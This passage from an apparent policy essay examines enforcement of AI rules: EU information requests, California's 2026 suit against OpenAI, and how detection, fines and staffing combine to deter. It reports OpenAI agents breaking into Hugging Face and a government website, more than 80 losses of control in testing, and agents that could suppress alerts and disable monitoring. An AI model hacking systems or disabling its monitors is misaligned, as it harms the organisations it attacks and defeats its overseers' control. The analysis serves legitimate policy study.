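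The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. They had to supply the summary and explain how they complied with copyright law. The duty to publish had applied to new models since August 2025, a year before anyone could enforce it. The size of the group suggests that many companies do little to meet a duty when no one can enforce it. Some may have had an innocent reason, because the Act gives companies until August 2027 to comply for models already on sale by August 2025.

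The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a developer of general-purpose models that ignores one or gives misleading answers risks the Act's maximum fine for such developers. Becker's formula applies unusually well here because the AI Office knows whom it wrote to and who hasn't replied, so the chance of detecting a developer that stays silent is close to 100%. A developer that gives a misleading account of its tests is less likely to be caught, because somebody has to notice that the account is misleading.

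If the answers are inadequate, the office can do its own evaluation of the model. It can then require the developer to fix problems, and in serious cases the Commission can restrict the model's availability or have the developer withdraw or recall it. A developer can easily recall a model that customers reach over the internet by switching it off, but that wouldn't work for published weights.

The office has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Businesses that build products on somebody else's model have a legal right to complain about the model's developer, and they could be valuable informants. A company that has built its software on Heron might notice that Heron behaves differently from how Alder's documents describe it, and would have a commercial reason to report this.

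By early December 2026 the AI Office had not announced any fine, restriction or recall involving a general-purpose model. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind. The requests may have led companies to improve their records or hire outside evaluators, but the answers are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether they did.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over that attack and similar incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. State attorneys general had warned the company in early August, in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), that they intended to take "decisive action". Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served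 a subpoena around the end of that month.

California had concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his stricter 2024 bill instead of vetoing it. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

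The state relied on two much older and more general laws. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which lets the state act against conduct that endangers a whole community. It does not list SB 53. That law could still matter, because breaking another statute may be an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but neither claim depends on it.

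The penalties under the Unfair Competition Law look tiny. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 of those cases each counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000.

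However, a court might count violations differently. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of a surgical mesh. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, and the total was so large because the company had distributed so many misleading communications. If a court found 200,000 violations by OpenAI, the maximum penalty would be $500 million for each defendant. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests its models. The changes to testing could cost OpenAI more than the penalties if they slowed research.

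### Safety statements as evidence

Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI itself.

| What OpenAI had disclosed | How the state uses it |
|---|---|
| Nearly a decade of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks | The company could foresee the attack |
| Assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments | These statements misled customers and the public |
| More than 80 losses of control, reported to the attorney general | Hugging Face was not an isolated case |
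| An October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | The problems continued after the attack |
| A later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise | The danger will grow |

The last two items appear in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In the complaint, the California Department of Justice also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing when it had evidence that its protections were too weak.

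Supporters of gates argue that written claims make a company answerable. This case gives them some encouragement, because a state is using OpenAI's written claims in court, even though the company made many of them voluntarily. A company that reads the complaint has a good reason to check that its monitoring is running before making public claims about it.

Enforcement also gives a developer a reason to disclose less. The complaint against OpenAI includes the company's warnings and research reports as well as its assurances. The assurances may have been misleading, but the warnings and reports were the sort of disclosure that regulators want. A competitor that had published nothing about its agents would have been harder to sue. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the state was singling out the company over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. This is a strong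 argument for making such disclosures compulsory, because a developer that honestly reported its losses of control would no longer stand out if every developer had to report them.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has revealed. The state alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). In response, the state cites a June case in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that held health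 statistics.

The suit may help answer this question. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could leave much of that evidence private. As of early December, no court had ruled on any of the claims.

OpenAI changed its conduct well before the suit. It strengthened its monitoring over the summer, and on 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". By then it had faced public embarrassment, a warning from several attorneys general and the start of a federal inquiry. Any of these, or the company's own alarm at what its agents had done, could have prompted the changes. The suit came too late to cause them, but the expectation of one might have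 contributed.

### Detection, penalties and staff

A company that breaks a rule is fined only if an official looks in the right place, recognises the violation and wins in court. The chance of a fine is the product of these three chances. Suppose an official has a 30% chance of looking at the right records, a 50% chance of recognising the violation once she does, and a 50% chance of then winning the case. Birch's chance of being fined is 7.5%. The table shows how this affects its $100 million gain from skipping the tests.

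| | Chance of looking | Chance of recognising | Chance of winning | Largest fine | Average cost to Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's maximum | 30% | 50% | 50% | $1 million | $75,000 |
| California's maximum, perfect enforcement | 100% | 100% | 100% | $1 million | $1 million |
| Europe's maximum | 30% | 50% | 50% | $1.5 billion | $113 million |
| Europe's maximum, staff who miss as much as New York City's did | 30% | 6% | 50% | $1.5 billion | $13 million |

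Under California's maximum fine, no improvement in detection would make fines alone deter a company as large as Birch. The legislature would have to raise the cap, perhaps by tying it to revenue as the European Union does. Europe's maximum is high enough, but whether it deters Birch depends on how well the staff who read the files recognise violations. Replacing competent staff with staff who recognise only one violation in 17 would cut the average cost from $113 million to $13 million, and Birch would skip the tests.

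These figures assume that regulators impose the maximum, which they may rarely do for a first offence. But the figures also leave out halts, lawsuits and lost customers. Including these would make detection more valuable in California than the table suggests, because an official can publicise a violation, and a judge can order the company to stop, only after the violation has been found.

Detection also depends on what the law requires companies to report. If California's reporting threshold excluded a break-in, the state could still learn of it only from the press, however many inspectors it had. Clear rules raise the last of the three chances, winning in court. The attorney general would find it much easier to prove that OpenAI published no tier for loss of control than to prove what an ambiguous clause meant.

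Good staff are probably the hardest part of enforcement to supply. A legislature can raise a fine with one vote, but a government has to compete with AI companies for people who can tell from a test report that the testers stopped too early. Bonta announced in 2025 that his office would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). A company like Birch could hire any of them away for a small fraction of what it would gain by releasing one model four weeks early.
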